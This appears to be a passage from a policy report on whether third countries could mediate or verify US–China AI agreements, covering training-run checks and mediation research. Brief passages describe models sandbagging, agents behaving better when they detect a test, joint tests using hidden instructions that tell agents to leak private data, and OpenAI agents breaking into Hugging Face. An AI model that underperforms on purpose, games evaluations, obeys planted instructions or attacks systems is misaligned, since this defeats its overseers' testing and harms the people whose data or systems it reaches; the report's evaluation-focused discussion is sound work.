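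The experts have sometimes been well ahead of the officials. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024 they proposed "red lines" for AI systems, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September they called for countries to prepare together for AI emergencies. Two years later Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel. The experts may have had no influence on that agreement, since the hotline of 1963 was a much better-known model.

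Experts continue to advise on the official dialogue. In October 2026, speakers at Brookings discussed how to make it work in practice (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). The Caixin commentary, by Gilad Abiri, proposes that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Abiri could present this proposal to Chinese readers without an invitation from any neutral government. Universities and newspapers are often the nearest substitute for a go-between in exchanging ideas.

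### What the hosts supplied besides a room

No host is known to have carried a message about AI between Washington and Beijing, and neither government had an obvious reason to ask one to. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and planned to meet again in Miami in December. In 1950, by contrast, India could be useful as a go-between because Washington had no ambassador in Beijing.

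The hosts have done more as drafters. Singapore helped scientists from the United States and China agree on a detailed list of research problems, and India found wording that more than 80 governments could support. Singapore's text is more useful because researchers can work from it. In Geneva in 1974, the neutral and nonaligned delegations had to settle a dispute between East and West. Neither Singapore nor India had to do the same for Washington and Beijing, because Singapore left out binding commitments and India left out most of what the Americans disliked.

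Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Nobody has drafted terms to settle this. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers from many countries, including China, share AI models. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the attack. Under the September texts, one could argue either way about whether Washington should have warned Beijing.

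Each government has a reason to avoid proposing a precise list of reportable incidents. A broad list would force it to admit embarrassing failures by its own companies, and a narrow one would look like an excuse for silence. Scientists meeting in Singapore could write a first draft, and either government could then accept it without having asked for it. Finland's task in June 1974 was similar, although the superpowers had already agreed on the wording. Singapore's membership of Pax Silica would probably not matter much, provided that Chinese scientists helped to write the list.

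None of the three hosts has checked compliance on AI for Washington and Beijing, and a promise like the one made in Shenzhen would be hard to verify. Seismologists could pick up Soviet nuclear tests from abroad, but no instrument outside a country can detect whether a person or a program ordered an attack.

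## Who could test AI systems for both Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments can compare how they test AI models without showing each other a model. Checking a promise about a particular model, such as a limit on the computing used to train it, is harder because someone would have to examine the model or the data centre where it was trained. Swedish seismologists did comparable work on nuclear tests, but no third country is known to have checked an American AI system for China or a Chinese one for the United States.

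### What a tester would have to check

Washington and Beijing could ask a tester to check three kinds of claim:

| Claim | Example of a rule | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | No release of a model that gives real help in building biological weapons | The model, or an unrestricted connection to it; weapons experts; secret test questions |
| How large a training run was | No run above a set number of calculations | The code, the data, saved copies of the model, and chips to repeat parts of the run |
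| Where chips are and what they do | No training at a data centre meant only for running finished models | Entry to the building, a list of its chips, and devices to monitor them |

For the first kind of claim, a developer could cheat by handing over a weaker model than the one it uses. *Summary* (2026), from the American research institute MIRI, suggests running the test in a secure part of the chip that can prove the weights match those in training or deployment. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. MIRI adds that in 2026 AI capabilities were still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

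For the other two kinds, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a tester has to confirm that the computing a developer declared went as described and that there was no undeclared computing, at known data centres or hidden ones. That paper considers only operations that use thousands of advanced chips for months. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) suggests that outsiders can detect a site with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but this figure rests on a single analysis, and the paper admits that it says little about deliberate concealment.

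All three checks need security that both sides trust, because a tester would hold files that other governments want to steal. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says that nobody believes any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a competent state.

### The network of government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing to a group of official AI testers. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government.

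*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a page from the British institute AISI, lists the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. Six of the ten were founders of Pax Silica, and the EU joined it later. The American institute is part of the standards agency NIST (2026), which promised that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

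Beijing is unlikely to accept this network as an impartial judge of Chinese models, but it could still use the network's published methods. In 2026 the members completed their first guide for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full capabilities.

### Singapore's joint tests

The network has published three joint tests, and Singapore helped lead all of them. The first was a pilot with the American and British institutes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third. The table omits the third test's cybersecurity part, which Britain led.

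| | Second test: chat | Third test: agents |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both with public weights | Two unnamed models, one with public weights |
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks | Up to 699 prompts per language, on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards | 156 tasks per language, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information |
| Main result | Safeguards in other languages were within about 10–15% of those in English | On average the two models passed about 46% and 23% of tasks |

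In the third test, each agent received a task and a set of simulated tools, such as a program for searching files. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file contained a hidden instruction to send out private data. Two other AI models and human annotators then read everything the agent did and marked it pass or fail.

The low pass rates exaggerate the danger somewhat. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed for these reasons. The organisers ran each combination of model and language only once and were more interested in the method than in the scores.

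Two of their findings matter for any future tester. At least seven times in English, agents noticed that they were in a simulation, and a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. The AI judges were also unreliable, disagreeing with the human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Disagreement was most common in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than people. A tester that relied on AI judges would also have to choose whose to use, and Washington would probably object to a Chinese judge and Beijing to an American one.

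*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes that led each of the three tests also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third test, but there is no record that Kenya or Canada ever ran a model themselves. The paper also covered twelve evaluation projects in Africa. Groups that designed their own tests but depended on others for computing never achieved more than partial independence, though this follows partly from how the study defines independence.

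By this measure, Singapore is the strongest candidate among the states that deal with both powers, since it can design a test, run it and organise other governments to take part. But it has shown this with models that were easy to obtain, in tests where no developer had to reveal a secret model and no government was trying to hide anything.

### The argument of "Brokerage in the Black Box"

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that middle-sized states gain influence because the great powers cannot verify each other's AI. The argument has four steps:

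1. Nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers, even with access to its weights, and this will not change soon.
2. Governments therefore have to rely on procedures such as audits and certificates. Regulators treat medicines in a similar way and approve drugs whose workings they do not fully understand.
3. The United States and China cannot credibly check each other's abilities or promises.
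4. Technically capable states with ties to both can therefore certify systems and translate between the two sets of rules, which gives them influence.

Tran finds three versions of this strategy. South Korea delays its commitments, Singapore works with each power on selected subjects, and India supplies ideas that many governments can adopt.

The evidence on South Korea concerns chips and does not involve testing AI systems for other countries. After the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. Korea had bargaining power because it makes more than 60% of the world's memory chips. But Washington considered withdrawing the waivers in 2025, so the case shows Korea's dependence on American permission at least as clearly as its influence.

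For Singapore, Tran cites a voluntary framework for managing AI, first published in 2019, which industry groups have used as a template. For India, the main evidence is the 2023 G20 summit, where India moved the discussion towards development and inclusion. Both are achievements, but neither involved an American or Chinese model that the other power wanted checked.

The argument also treats two problems as one. The first is that nobody understands the models well, and a laboratory in Singapore would understand them no better than one in California. The second is that developers keep their models secret. A third party could help with that if both sides were willing to show it what they hide from each other. The comparison with medicines fails here, because a drug regulator can keep a product off the market until the company hands over its data, and Singapore has no such power over OpenAI or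 a Chinese developer.

Tran does not claim to have a full causal theory, and the argument may describe an opportunity better than it describes the present. Some evidence supports that reading. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have opened laboratories in Singapore and that the Chinese company Tencent has increased its investment there. Singaporean officials can therefore easily meet people from both sides, but local offices probably lack the authority to hand over a parent company's models.

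### What the verification proposals leave for third countries

Researchers who design ways to verify AI agreements mostly give third countries a smaller part than Tran does. Harack and colleagues propose the most important one, a "neutral" data centre that both sides have inspected down to the chips. It would work with a second inspected data centre in the country under scrutiny:

1. During training, equipment at the developer's data centre computes a short code from each important file. The code does not reveal the file, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the file later.
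2. The developer sends the files, encrypted, to the neutral data centre.
3. Software that both sides have approved compares the files with the codes and checks them against the agreed rules.
4. Only the result comes out.

In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave the building unless both sides agreed. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers on its own if it feared an attack. Harack and colleagues think a neutral state may be one of the best places for such a site, but they see no reason to believe it would give the host much diplomatic or military power. Using several sites in different countries would give each host even less power, since none could threaten to shut the system down. The host would supply land and electricity, and the two rivals would do the checking. This is close to the opposite of Tran's conclusion.

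Their report mentions a few larger roles in passing. A third party could hold one of the keys needed to decrypt the files, or supply one of three monitoring devices that raise an alarm if their records disagree. States could also send teams of experts to inspect one another, as they already do for money-laundering rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews schemes in which a large training run could start only after every party had approved it cryptographically. A third state with a vote in such a scheme could block a run. No Cold War tester had that much power, and the great powers would probably be slow to grant it.

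Other proposals focus on the two powers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, to track chips and limit training. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the two countries start by telling each other where their main data centres are and what their models can do. On 24 November 2026, American, Chinese and other researchers published a joint paper on the subject in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). Like the Brookings and Tsinghua experts, they did not need a third government to bring them together.

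Much of the equipment is still experimental. The engineering firm Amodo describes two pilots in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. In the first, Amodo is connecting monitoring devices to a single rack of Nvidia chips and repeating parts of the chips' work to see whether the results match. In the second, a startup called Lucid Computing lets a government-funded team attack its devices and publish what it finds, including the failures. Both companies want to sell this technology, so the published attack results will be more informative than their own descriptions.

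The middle powers have done little to prepare either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 127 records of prohibitions on AI and found that 56% did not specify who would detect a breach. A government that cannot detect violations at home is not ready to detect them in China or the United States.

### Why a model is harder to check than a nuclear test

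The Swedish seismologists could work from abroad, but an AI tester needs permission for almost everything. Satellites can show a large data centre, and anyone can test a model whose developer has published the weights, but neither method reveals what a secret model can do. A government that dislikes a tester's last report can refuse access to the next model.

The tester would also depend on the countries it was checking. Most of the likely candidates use American chips, and Kazakhstan has already had to wait for an American export licence. According to Tran, Singapore's large data centres belong mostly to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Fortune (2025) quotes an economist there who called the country the kind of "trusted node" that Washington wants for its supply chains, a description that would do little to reassure Beijing. A tester could avoid American equipment by using Chinese chips and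 models, but Washington would then have the same doubts. Since the Crypto AG affair, a neutral country's label on a sealed machine has offered little assurance.

This dependence matters more for some checks than for others. SAfriSenti, one of the African projects in Adan and colleagues' study, became highly independent with university hardware, some rented computing and no outside funding. Tests of a finished model can be cheap. The danger is that a supplier could cut off a tester halfway through its work, so the terms of supply matter more than the number of chips.

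Developers' fear of losing secrets may be the biggest obstacle. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons, to protect their trade secrets. AI companies have more to lose, since a thief who copies a model's weights has the whole product. A laboratory that held both American and Chinese models would also be among the world's most attractive targets for spies.

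### Inspectors, shared equipment, UN bodies and private evaluators

The rivals could avoid these problems by inspecting each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah (Uppsala University, 2026). Each side trusted its own people, and neither needed a neutral. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections can often stand in for technology that doesn't yet exist. But nobody can settle a disagreement between paired inspectors, as the supervisory commission in Korea found.

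Jointly built equipment could do some of the same work with fewer people. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record traffic on the cable linking a data centre to the outside world, so that it could be checked later. The inspectors at Votkinsk similarly watched the gate and not the assembly line. The design does not require a processor that both sides trust, so it matters less who makes the chips. It is only an outline, however, and monitoring a gateway cannot show everything that happens inside the building.

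A UN body would have a better claim to impartiality than any single state. The OPCW, the chemical weapons body, has about a hundred inspectors and uses laboratories in several countries. An AI agency could send one model to several laboratories and compare their results. But each extra copy of a model, unlike an extra soil sample, would create another opportunity for theft. Washington's hostility to UN governance of AI also makes such an agency unlikely for now.

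Private evaluators already do some of this work for governments. METR, an American non-profit with expertise that most governments lack, has a contract to help the EU's AI Office with methods for assessing whether people could lose control of an AI system. Beijing would have little reason to trust an American organisation with a secret Chinese model, but it might accept METR's methods if Chinese scientists could repeat the tests themselves.

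### One training run, checked by Singapore

Suppose that the United States and China agree to limit every training run to 10²⁶ calculations, and that they ask Singapore to check. A Chinese developer plans a run on 20,000 chips, each about as fast as an H100, for 60 days. Such a chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. The size of the run would be:

20,000 chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ calculations

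This is less than half the limit. The table follows the check from the declaration to the verdict:

| What Singapore would do | How Beijing could refuse | How Washington could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the developer's plan for the run | Leave out military data centres | Call the plan incomplete |
| Count the chips and inspect the cables | Reject inspectors from a Pax Silica country | Insist on sending its own |
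| Install devices that record traffic and power use | Reject devices with American parts | Reject devices with Chinese parts |
| Repeat parts of the run at a secure site in Singapore | Forbid the model to leave China | Deny the site an export licence for its chips |
| Account for everything else the chips did | Call the other work a state secret | Treat any gap as a violation |
| Tell both governments whether the run kept to the limit | Dispute a finding against it | Dispute a finding in Beijing's favour, since it has not seen the evidence |

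The technical part may be easier than the politics. The developer could divide the training run into 10,000 slices and save a copy of the model at the start and end of each. Singapore would then pick 60 slices at random and repeat them. If the developer had falsified 5% of the slices, Singapore would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of picking at least one false slice, far better odds than the test ban inspectors of 1962 would have had.

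Repeating 60 slices would take 0.6% of the original computing. Singapore could do it in about two weeks with 500 chips, and could buy those before the agreement took effect, so an American threat to withhold chips would be much less effective. This estimate assumes that Singapore can recognise a false slice. That may be hard, because repeated AI calculations rarely match exactly and a developer might hide changes within the permitted difference.

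Chip time outside the training run is a bigger problem. If the same 20,000 chips had been in the building for 180 days, they could have done about 12 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is over the limit. Singapore would have to show that the developer had not continued training during the other 120 days. The monitoring devices have to be in place before the run starts, because a tester who arrives afterwards can only read the developer's own records.

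American and Chinese inspectors could do most of this without Singapore, which would provide the secure site and, if the two teams disagreed, a third party's verdict. Washington would want the same right to dispute that verdict when the model was American. The American developer would probably be the first to object to sending the model abroad.

Even a perfect check of this run would not reveal a second data centre that Beijing had not declared. To find one, Washington would rely on its satellites, its spies and perhaps a Chinese whistleblower, and Singapore could add little.

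## Whether a go-between has to be neutral: research on mediation

Singapore's verdict on a Chinese training run would be useful only if Washington and Beijing both believed it. In 1975, Saadia Touval, a political scientist at Tel Aviv University, challenged the common-sense view that people believe a third party when it has nothing to gain from the outcome. Egypt's president had just benefited from mediation by Henry Kissinger, whose government was Israel's main supporter. Researchers have argued ever since about whether a mediator has to be neutral, at first with case studies and later with game theory and statistics.

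### Why a mediator that only wants peace may not be believed

In April 1982 Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic. Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, tried to talk the Argentine generals into withdrawing. He sent an envoy to tell their leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that the British would fight and the United States would support them. Galtieri answered, "The British won't fight," but they did, and Argentina lost the islands.

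Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, compares this with a warning that worked. In June 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia over Kosovo, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade. The Russians told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's latest terms. Haig sympathised with Britain, so he would have warned Galtieri whether or not the warning was true. Russia sympathised with Serbia and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger. (Another scholar, Andrew Stigler, doubts both that Russia was still on Milošević's side and that the threat of invasion mattered much.)

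Kydd turned this idea into a model with four steps:

1. One state is content with what it holds. A second state may or may not be willing to fight for more, and the first doesn't know which.
2. A mediator gets some information about the second state's willingness to fight, which may be wrong.
3. The mediator tells the first state what it has learned, or lies.
4. The first state decides how much to concede, and the second accepts or fights.

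The mediator always loses something if there is a war. A biased mediator also prefers one side's terms, while an unbiased one doesn't care what the terms are. An unbiased mediator does best by always warning one state that its opponent will fight, whether or not this is true, because a state that believes the warning will concede more, which makes war less likely. The state can work this out, so it ignores the warning.

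The mediator also needs its own source of information. A state that would bluff to its rival would bluff to a mediator too, so asking that state directly is little help. Fey and Ramsay similarly conclude that a mediator with no information of its own adds nothing, whatever its bias.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100. A holds 60 of it and B holds 40. B will certainly accept if A gives up 20. If A gives up nothing, a resolute B will fight and a bluffing B will back down. In a war, A could expect to keep 40 but would suffer losses worth 30, so war is worth 10 to A.

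A thinks there is a 25% chance that B is resolute. Refusing to concede is then worth 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 10 = 47.5, and conceding is worth 40. A therefore refuses and runs a 25% risk of war. It would concede only if it thought that chance was above 40%.

The mediator has a report on B, and such reports are right 75% of the time. If the report is that B will fight, the chance that B is resolute rises to 50%, and A should concede. If the report is that B is bluffing, the chance falls to 10%, and A should refuse. An honest mediator would cut the risk of war from 25% to about 6% and raise A's expected result from 47.5 to 49.4.

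Whether the mediator is honest depends on what it wants. Suppose it loses 30 if there is a war and values each unit of A's territory at *w*. If *w* is 0, the mediator has no interest in the territory, and if *w* is negative, the mediator favours B. The table gives the mediator's expected payoffs when A believes what it says.

| Value of *w* | Report: B is bluffing | Report: B will fight | Always honest? |
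|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (favours B) | Truth −32, lie −20 | Truth −20, lie −40 | No |
| 0 (wants only peace) | Truth −3, lie 0 | Truth 0, lie −15 | No |
| 0.5 (favours A) | Truth 26, lie 20 | Truth 20, lie 10 | Yes |
| 2 (keener than A itself) | Truth 113, lie 80 | Truth 80, lie 85 | No |

If the mediator receives a report that B is bluffing, telling the truth is worth 58*w* − 3 to it and a false warning is worth 40*w*, so it is honest only if *w* is above one sixth. If the report is that B will fight, the truth is worth 40*w* and a false reassurance is worth 50*w* − 15, so it is honest only if *w* is below 1.5. A can rely on a mediator whose *w* is between those limits. The mediator that wants only peace would warn that B will fight even after a report that B is bluffing, so A learns nothing from the warning.

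Of the four functions, this model best fits carrying messages when the messenger adds its own judgement of what the other side will do. India passed on China's warning in October 1950. The warning was true, but Western governments would have had some reason to doubt any messenger who leaned towards Beijing or wanted to keep the war small. The model does not apply to hosting, because neither side has to believe the host.

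### When each side fears that the other will cheat

Two governments may both want a deal and still not sign it, because each suspects the other of planning to break it. Kydd (2005), in *The Honest Broker*, models a mediator that knows something about how the two have behaved before and can vouch for them or warn against them. Bias does harm in this model, because the mediator can be honest with both sides in a single negotiation only if it prefers no deal to one in which either side exploits the other.

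Another example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose A will keep the deal and has asked the mediator about B. The mediator gains 10 if both sides keep the deal and nothing if there is no deal. The chance that B will keep the deal is 90% after a good report and 50% after a bad one.

| If B cheats, the mediator | Vouching after a good report | Vouching after a bad report | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
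| Loses 20 | 7 | −5 | Vouches only after a good report |
| Does not care | 9 | 5 | Always vouches |
| Gains 5 (favours B) | 9.5 | 7.5 | Always vouches |

As in the earlier model, a mediator that cares only about getting an agreement is useless. A useful mediator wants a compromise and would be unhappy to see either side cheated. Kydd describes it as biased, in a sense, towards both sides. Such a mediator sounds more like a hedger that trades with both Washington and Beijing than a neutral state with no interest in their dispute.

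A mediator's desire for future work can make up for moderate bias. If governments stop using a mediator that has vouched for a cheat, the mediator has a reason to be careful about whom it vouches for. Kydd suggests that UN officials and the Scandinavian countries may have such reputations to protect. President Bill Clinton had much to gain from an Israeli–Palestinian agreement at Camp David in 2000 and little reason to consider future work as a mediator.

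This model fits supervising and testing, where a third party reports whether each side is keeping its promises. One of its lesser results is that a mediator that favours A can still be honest with A about B, because it doesn't want A to be cheated, but B can't trust what it says about A. A laboratory in a NATO country could therefore reassure Washington about Soviet nuclear tests, as NORSAR did, but Moscow would have had less reason to accept its word about American tests without checking the data.

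### Leverage

The mediator cannot offer or threaten anything in either model. Zartman and Touval (1985), in *International Mediation*, treat mediation as a branch of power politics, in which mediators have their own interests and weigh what they stand to gain and lose. Their eight cases include Soviet mediation between India and Pakistan in 1966 and Algeria's part in freeing the American hostages in 1981. In a later essay, which Kydd quotes, they call leverage "the ticket to mediation".

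In this view a side may accept a mediator that favours its opponent because it expects the mediator to bring the opponent along. Zartman (2008), in *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation*, lists five sources of leverage:

- persuasion, or convincing the parties that a settlement would be better than continuing the dispute
- extraction, or getting each side to make an offer that the other finds attractive
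- termination, or threatening to stop mediating
- deprivation, or withholding help from a side that refuses
- gratification, or adding rewards such as aid or weapons

After the Falklands War, Switzerland tried to mediate between Britain and Argentina and failed, though it was unbiased. Argentina's new democratic government turned to the United States because it was close to Britain and might be able to bring Britain to negotiations. American mediation eventually helped the two countries restore diplomatic relations. America's closeness to Britain had made Haig's warning worthless in 1982, when his task was to describe British intentions, but it was an advantage now that the task was to influence them.

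A mediator that favours one side but can't influence it is in a poor position. When the UN tried to reunite Cyprus, Turkey considered the European Union biased towards the Greek Cypriots and expected it to secure their agreement. But the EU had already promised Cyprus membership without conditions, so it had little left to offer the Greek Cypriots.

The leverage argument applies better to great powers than to the states that might mediate on AI. The United States could send Israel arms while pressing it to withdraw from the Sinai. Singapore has nothing comparable to offer Washington or withhold from it, and joining an American grouping would not change that. Zartman also admits that leverage is scarce and usually amounts to persuasion, and that mediation depends mainly on how much the parties feel they need it. Algeria had little power over the United States or Iran in 1981, but both wanted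 a settlement.

### What the statistical studies found

The statistical evidence is mixed. In *Research on Bias in Mediation*, Svensson (2013) reviews his own work on civil wars. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (Menninga 2024) looks at teams of mediators, and *Leanings and Dealings* looks at international organisations. The table also includes Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between states, as Kydd reports it.

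| Study | Data | Measure of bias | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelpi | Crises of 1918–1988 mediated by state leaders | The mediator's alliance with one side | A challenger allied with the mediator did worse |
| Svensson | Civil wars, 1989–2003 | Earlier support for the government or the rebels | Mediators that favoured the government were especially good at getting settlements |
| Menninga | Civil wars, 1989–2005 | The combined leanings of all the mediators | Small teams with a friend of each side were more likely to get an agreement |
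| *Leanings and Dealings* | Civil wars mediated by international organisations, 1975–2004 | Member states' support for the combatants | Organisations with members backing both sides did better than disinterested ones |

Other studies find that impartiality helps. *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (Rauchhaus, 2006) combines a model with quantitative analysis and finds that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* (Beber, 2012) also considers biased mediators relatively ineffective and offers qualitative evidence. *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest* (Lee, 2013) finds that success depends on the sum of a mediator's impartiality and its interest in the dispute, which suggests that more of one can make up for less of the other.

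Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Rauchhaus counts a mediator as neutral if it wants a compromise between the two sides' demands, while the unbiased mediator in Kydd's 2003 paper has no preference about the terms, so the two results can both be right. Burcu Savun, in a 2008 article that Menninga summarises, separates absolute bias, a mediator's ties to one side, from relative bias, which compares its ties to both, and argues that relative bias matters more. A government with equally close ties to Washington and Beijing would have high absolute bias but almost no relative bias.

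Svensson's way of counting may also overstate the success of biased mediators. He classes a mediation as biased if any of the mediators had taken a side, so some of the successes belong to teams that included a neutral. He considers such mixed teams promising. He also thinks neutrals can help by bringing in a stronger mediator, as Sweden did in the late 1980s when it mediated between the United States and the Palestine Liberation Organization.

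The style of mediation also affects the outcome. In *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues (2006) studied international crises from 1918 to 2001 and distinguished three styles: facilitation (close to hosting and carrying messages), formulation (close to drafting) and manipulation (using leverage). Manipulation did the most to produce formal agreements and end crises, while facilitation did the most to reduce tension afterwards. Weak go-betweens may therefore achieve more than the number of signed agreements suggests.

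### Mediators do not get their cases at random

All these comparisons have the same weakness. A mediator's record depends on how hard its disputes are to settle, just as a doctor's depends on how sick the patients are.

Suppose biased and neutral mediators are equally skilled, and both settle 60% of easy disputes and 20% of hard ones (these numbers are invented too). If 80% of biased mediators get easy disputes and 80% of neutral mediators get hard ones, the biased mediators will settle 52% of their disputes and the neutral ones 28%. A researcher who could not measure difficulty would conclude that bias nearly doubles the chance of success, even though it has no effect.

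Mediators don't enter disputes at random, and nobody knows which way this skews the findings. Menninga notes that governments and rebels tend to call in mediators for the disputes they can't settle themselves. Svensson finds that in unarmed conflicts, mediators from inside the society improve the chance of a settlement but tend to choose the easiest situations. Beber argues that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are the least likely to offer to mediate. If that is right, the best potential mediators are largely missing from the data.

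The parties also reject some candidates. In the model in *Biased Mediation*, parties accept a biased mediator as long as the bias is not too great, and that mediator can then be as effective as an unbiased one. Data on mediations that took place therefore cannot show how much harm strong bias would do. For example, Moscow turned down Switzerland as a protecting power in 2022, so there is no Swiss mandate for researchers to record as a failure. For a hedger thinking of joining a bloc, the risk of being rejected as a go-between may matter more than any loss of effectiveness after both sides accept it.

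Experiments avoid the problem because researchers can assign mediators at random. In *When Does Mediation Work?*, Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux had pairs of people bargain in a laboratory after a task in which nobody could be sure whether effort or luck explained the results. They tested when a neutral mediator makes the outcome fairer and more efficient, and describe the causal evidence on mediation as limited. But a laboratory mediator has no alliance to honour and no supply of computer chips to lose, so researchers can learn little about Singapore from such experiments.

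### Do allies mediate more often, and do they succeed?

Owsiak and Frazier (2014), in *The Conflict Management Efforts of Allies in Interstate Disputes*, examined militarised disputes between states from 1946 to 2000 and found that allies were more likely than non-allies to try to manage their partners' disputes. This makes sense because an ally has more to lose if its partner goes to war and usually hears about trouble early.

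Kydd cites a study by Jacob Bercovitch and Allison Houston of 364 mediation efforts after 1945, in which mediators from the same bloc as the disputants tended to succeed more often than others. However, disputes within a bloc may be easier to settle, because the two sides share other interests and perhaps a patron who wants the quarrel to end. No state belongs to an alliance that includes both the United States and China. Kazakhstan's membership of both AI groupings is the nearest equivalent, but it is a much weaker tie than an alliance.

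Gelpi's result suggests that an alliance helps a mediator restrain its ally, but many of the mediators in his data were great powers dealing with smaller partners. A small state that wants to restrain Washington is in the opposite position. Most of the newer studies are about civil wars, in which a recognised government faces weaker rebels. None of the studies here is specifically about small states mediating between two superpowers, so the case histories are probably a better guide to that than the statistics.

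### What a hedger would gain and lose by joining a bloc

A hedger that joined the American side would probably find it easier to persuade Washington. If it reported that Beijing would never accept a certain kind of inspection, American officials would have less reason to suspect it of pleading China's case. Harold Macmillan had this advantage with President Kennedy during the test ban talks. The new member could also vouch to Washington for China's compliance. Its influence would be limited, because a small ally can seldom make its patron follow its advice.

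Chinese officials would discount the new member's assurances about American behaviour, and they might also tell it less. Kydd explains that good mediators are rare because they have to favour one side and still know the other well. Haig could judge British intentions because of his long association with British officials, but the same association made him useless to Argentina. A former hedger would start with both qualities, as a friend of Washington with good contacts in Beijing. If those contacts then faded, it would be most useful to Washington soon after it joined.

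Signing a declaration doesn't necessarily change what a government wants. A government that joined Pax Silica for the investment might still prefer a compromise between the two powers and dislike cheating by either. But Beijing can more easily see that a government has signed than what it wants. China has held trade talks in South Korea and endorsed India's summit text, which shows that it will accept Pax Silica members as hosts and drafters, but it could do both without having to believe anything the host told it.

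Two states, one aligned with each bloc, could divide the work that a single hedging state does now. A member of Pax Silica could check Chinese systems and report to Washington, while a member of WAICO checked American systems and reported to Beijing. Menninga's results for mediation teams with a friend on each side give this some support, at least for reaching an agreement. But if the two states' findings conflicted, nobody could break the tie, as with the paired inspectors in Korea.

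Beijing might even have a reason to choose a tester that favoured Washington. Svensson argues that rebels can make their promises more convincing by accepting a mediator that favours the government. Similarly, Washington would trust a favourable report on a Chinese model more if it came from a US partner country than from a neutral one. China would accept such a tester only if it badly wanted the agreement and did not expect the tester to pass its secrets to the United States.
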